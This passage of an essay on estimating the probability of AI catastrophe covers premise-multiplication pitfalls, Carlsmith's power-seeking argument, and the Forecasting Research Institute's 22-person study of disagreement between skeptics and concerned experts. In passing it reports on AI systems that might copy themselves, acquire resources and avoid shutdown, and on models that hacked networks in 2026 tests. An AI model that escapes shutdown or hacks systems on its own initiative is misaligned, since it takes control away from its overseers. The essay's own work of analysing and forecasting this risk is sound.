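People also hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Someone who gives each of ten premises a 90% chance will multiply them to get 35%, even if each premise is close to inevitable. And the conclusion can be true even when a premise is false, because disaster may happen in another way. The four-step example leaves out the possibility that people will gradually hand over control to AI systems that never tried to take it. If the skeptic thought there was a further 3% chance of that, her estimate for permanent loss of control would rise from 4% to 7%.

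Carlsmith accepts much of this. He calls his total a lower bound for power-seeking AI and would add a percentage point or two for routes his premises miss. But he replies that a short argument or a direct guess at the conclusion can hide steps that must all happen. So he rewrote his argument with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%. He also restated the premises as ways of avoiding disaster and got a 95% chance of avoiding it. These results support his estimate less than they seem to, because he had deliberately made the numbers consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

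The same trick can make survival look unlikely. Someone could argue that humanity will survive only if researchers solve alignment, every leading company uses the solution, nobody steals a dangerous model, and governments keep enforcing the rules. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met, the chance of survival is only 41%. If the same person also multiplies out a chain of disasters and gets a 5% chance of doom, at least one of the chains is wrong, since the two chances should add up to 100%. A reader can quickly catch this kind of error by working out the chances of both survival and doom.

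### Eight weeks of argument

People who go through the premises patiently may still disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for an "adversarial collaboration" to find out why worried experts and skeptics remained so far apart. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked.

Each side had 11 people. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of them. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, during which they had to summarize that person's views. The median skeptic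 put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

By the end, each group could describe the other's arguments well, but their estimates had hardly changed. The median skeptic's probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the skeptics' arguments.

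Some of the gap came from how the study defined the outcome, as in the four-step example. The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so an AI takeover that left billions of people alive would not have qualified. When the organizers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the two groups' medians were 32% and 1%, a 32-fold gap compared with more than 160-fold for the main question. That gap is still very large, so the groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

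The disagreement also depended on the time frame. When the organizers asked about a longer list of bad outcomes, including widespread misery, over the next thousand years, the concerned group's median estimate was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%. Both groups thought AI would almost certainly outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450.

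The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. The best one for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The median skeptic gave such a finding a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would become slightly less worried if it didn't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

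After weeks of studying the arguments, the participants still depended heavily on who held a view. Of the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Skeptics trusted superforecasters, and the concerned group trusted well-known alignment researchers. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said they wouldn't change their own estimates at all if most of five named researchers halved theirs.

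The two groups also disagreed about what kind of argument to trust. The concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted evidence of AI doing something dangerous. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither starting point is foolish, and no event before 2030 is likely to show which is the better guide to superintelligence.

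The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how common these views are. It is better evidence that the disagreement can persist through a long and fairly polite discussion.

### What would change their minds?

One of the study's cruxes has already happened. The organizers asked whether, by 2030, an AI would be responsible for solving at least one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 counts, because the question required only that people had used an AI to find the key pieces of the solution. The skeptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%.

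But both groups had said in advance that the proof would make little difference to their estimates. The skeptics' median estimate of catastrophe was 0.12% with the proof and 0.10% without it. The concerned group's was 20% with it and about 24% without. By the participants' own account, then, the proof is very weak evidence about whether AI will destroy humanity. They had spent only about ten minutes on the question, so some may see it differently now.

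A second crux was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after the system had sought power. The organizers counted hacking on its own initiative as power-seeking, and the break-ins of 2026 arguably qualify, though the testers had told the models to hack something. But repairing a faulty test isn't disabling the model, so the question remains open. The answer would matter more to the concerned group than the Riemann proof would, since their median estimate was 30% if a developer did try this and about 18% if none did.

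The METR crux runs until the end of 2030. The British tests in which OpenAI's models broke into a hardened network are relevant to part of it, since a model with that skill could steal computing power. The tests did not show that a model can also copy itself and escape shutdown.

For some events, people don't agree on which way the evidence points. The organizers asked about a year of economic growth above 15% before 2070. Ten participants said this would make them more worried about AI, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Such growth would show that AI was extremely powerful, but also that people had managed to use it productively. The concerned group also gave inconsistent answers about two AI disasters in a row, the second much worse than the first. After ten minutes' thought, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe in that case was 37%, above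 their starting estimate. When the organizers asked for a more considered forecast, the median was 17%, below the starting estimate.

It helps to ask in advance what would disprove a claim, because people who decide what an event means only after it has happened can fit almost anything into the view they already hold. Probability theory also requires that a person's estimate today, to be consistent, equal the average of the estimates she might have later, weighted by how likely each is. So if an event would raise her estimate, its absence must lower it. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and says this would raise her estimate to 28%. If AI doesn't develop these abilities by then, her estimate has to fall to 15.7% to keep the average at 20% (0.35 × 28%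 + 0.65 × 15.7%).

Anyone who counts bad behavior by today's models as evidence of danger therefore has to count good behavior as at least weak evidence of safety. The same rule applies to Marcus. If the lack of a convincing extinction scenario makes him feel safer, a convincing one would have to make him more worried, and he should be able to say roughly what it would need to contain.

### When the number matters

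Most readers will not arrive at a precise probability this way, and they may not need one. Aryeh Englander, the graduate student whom Marcus quoted in 2023 on why p(doom) matters, expanded on this in a comment under the essay. He would first ask at what probabilities a decision would change. If people would do the same thing at any risk between 10% and 90%, and every plausible estimate lies in that range, they have no reason to work out a more exact figure.

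Suppose the proponent and the skeptic agree that governments should require outside testing of powerful AI if the chance of permanently losing control of it is above 1%, and halt its development if the chance is above 15%. The proponent estimates 20% and the skeptic 4%, so both support testing but only the proponent supports a halt. Months of research that narrowed the skeptic's estimate to between 3% and 5% would not change either decision. But if they applied the same thresholds to extinction, which the skeptic puts at 0.4%, she would oppose even testing. The choice of outcome can therefore change which policies a person supports.

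One skeptic in the institute's study thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% or a 25% chance that most of humanity will die, because both are "too damn high". That is reasonable for precautions with small downsides, but it can't be right for all of them. In this example, Marcus's "maybe 3%" would justify testing but not a halt.

Englander admits that choosing the thresholds is much harder than explaining what they are for. Two people can agree that the risk is 4% and still disagree about a halt, because one of them cares more about the cures and wealth that AI might bring. More evidence about superintelligence won't settle that argument, so they would do better to discuss what they are willing to give up.

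When a better estimate would affect a decision, Englander suggests dividing the main question into smaller ones and giving each to the relevant experts, such as machine-learning questions to machine-learning researchers and economics questions to economists. He says he has rarely seen this done. In the four-step example, AI researchers are better placed to judge whether a superintelligence would seek power, and specialists in disease and war to judge whether anyone would survive if it won. A reader can also leave some of these questions unanswered. If the skeptic supports outside testing because of the 4% chance of losing control, she doesn't need to know whether the AI would then kill everybody.
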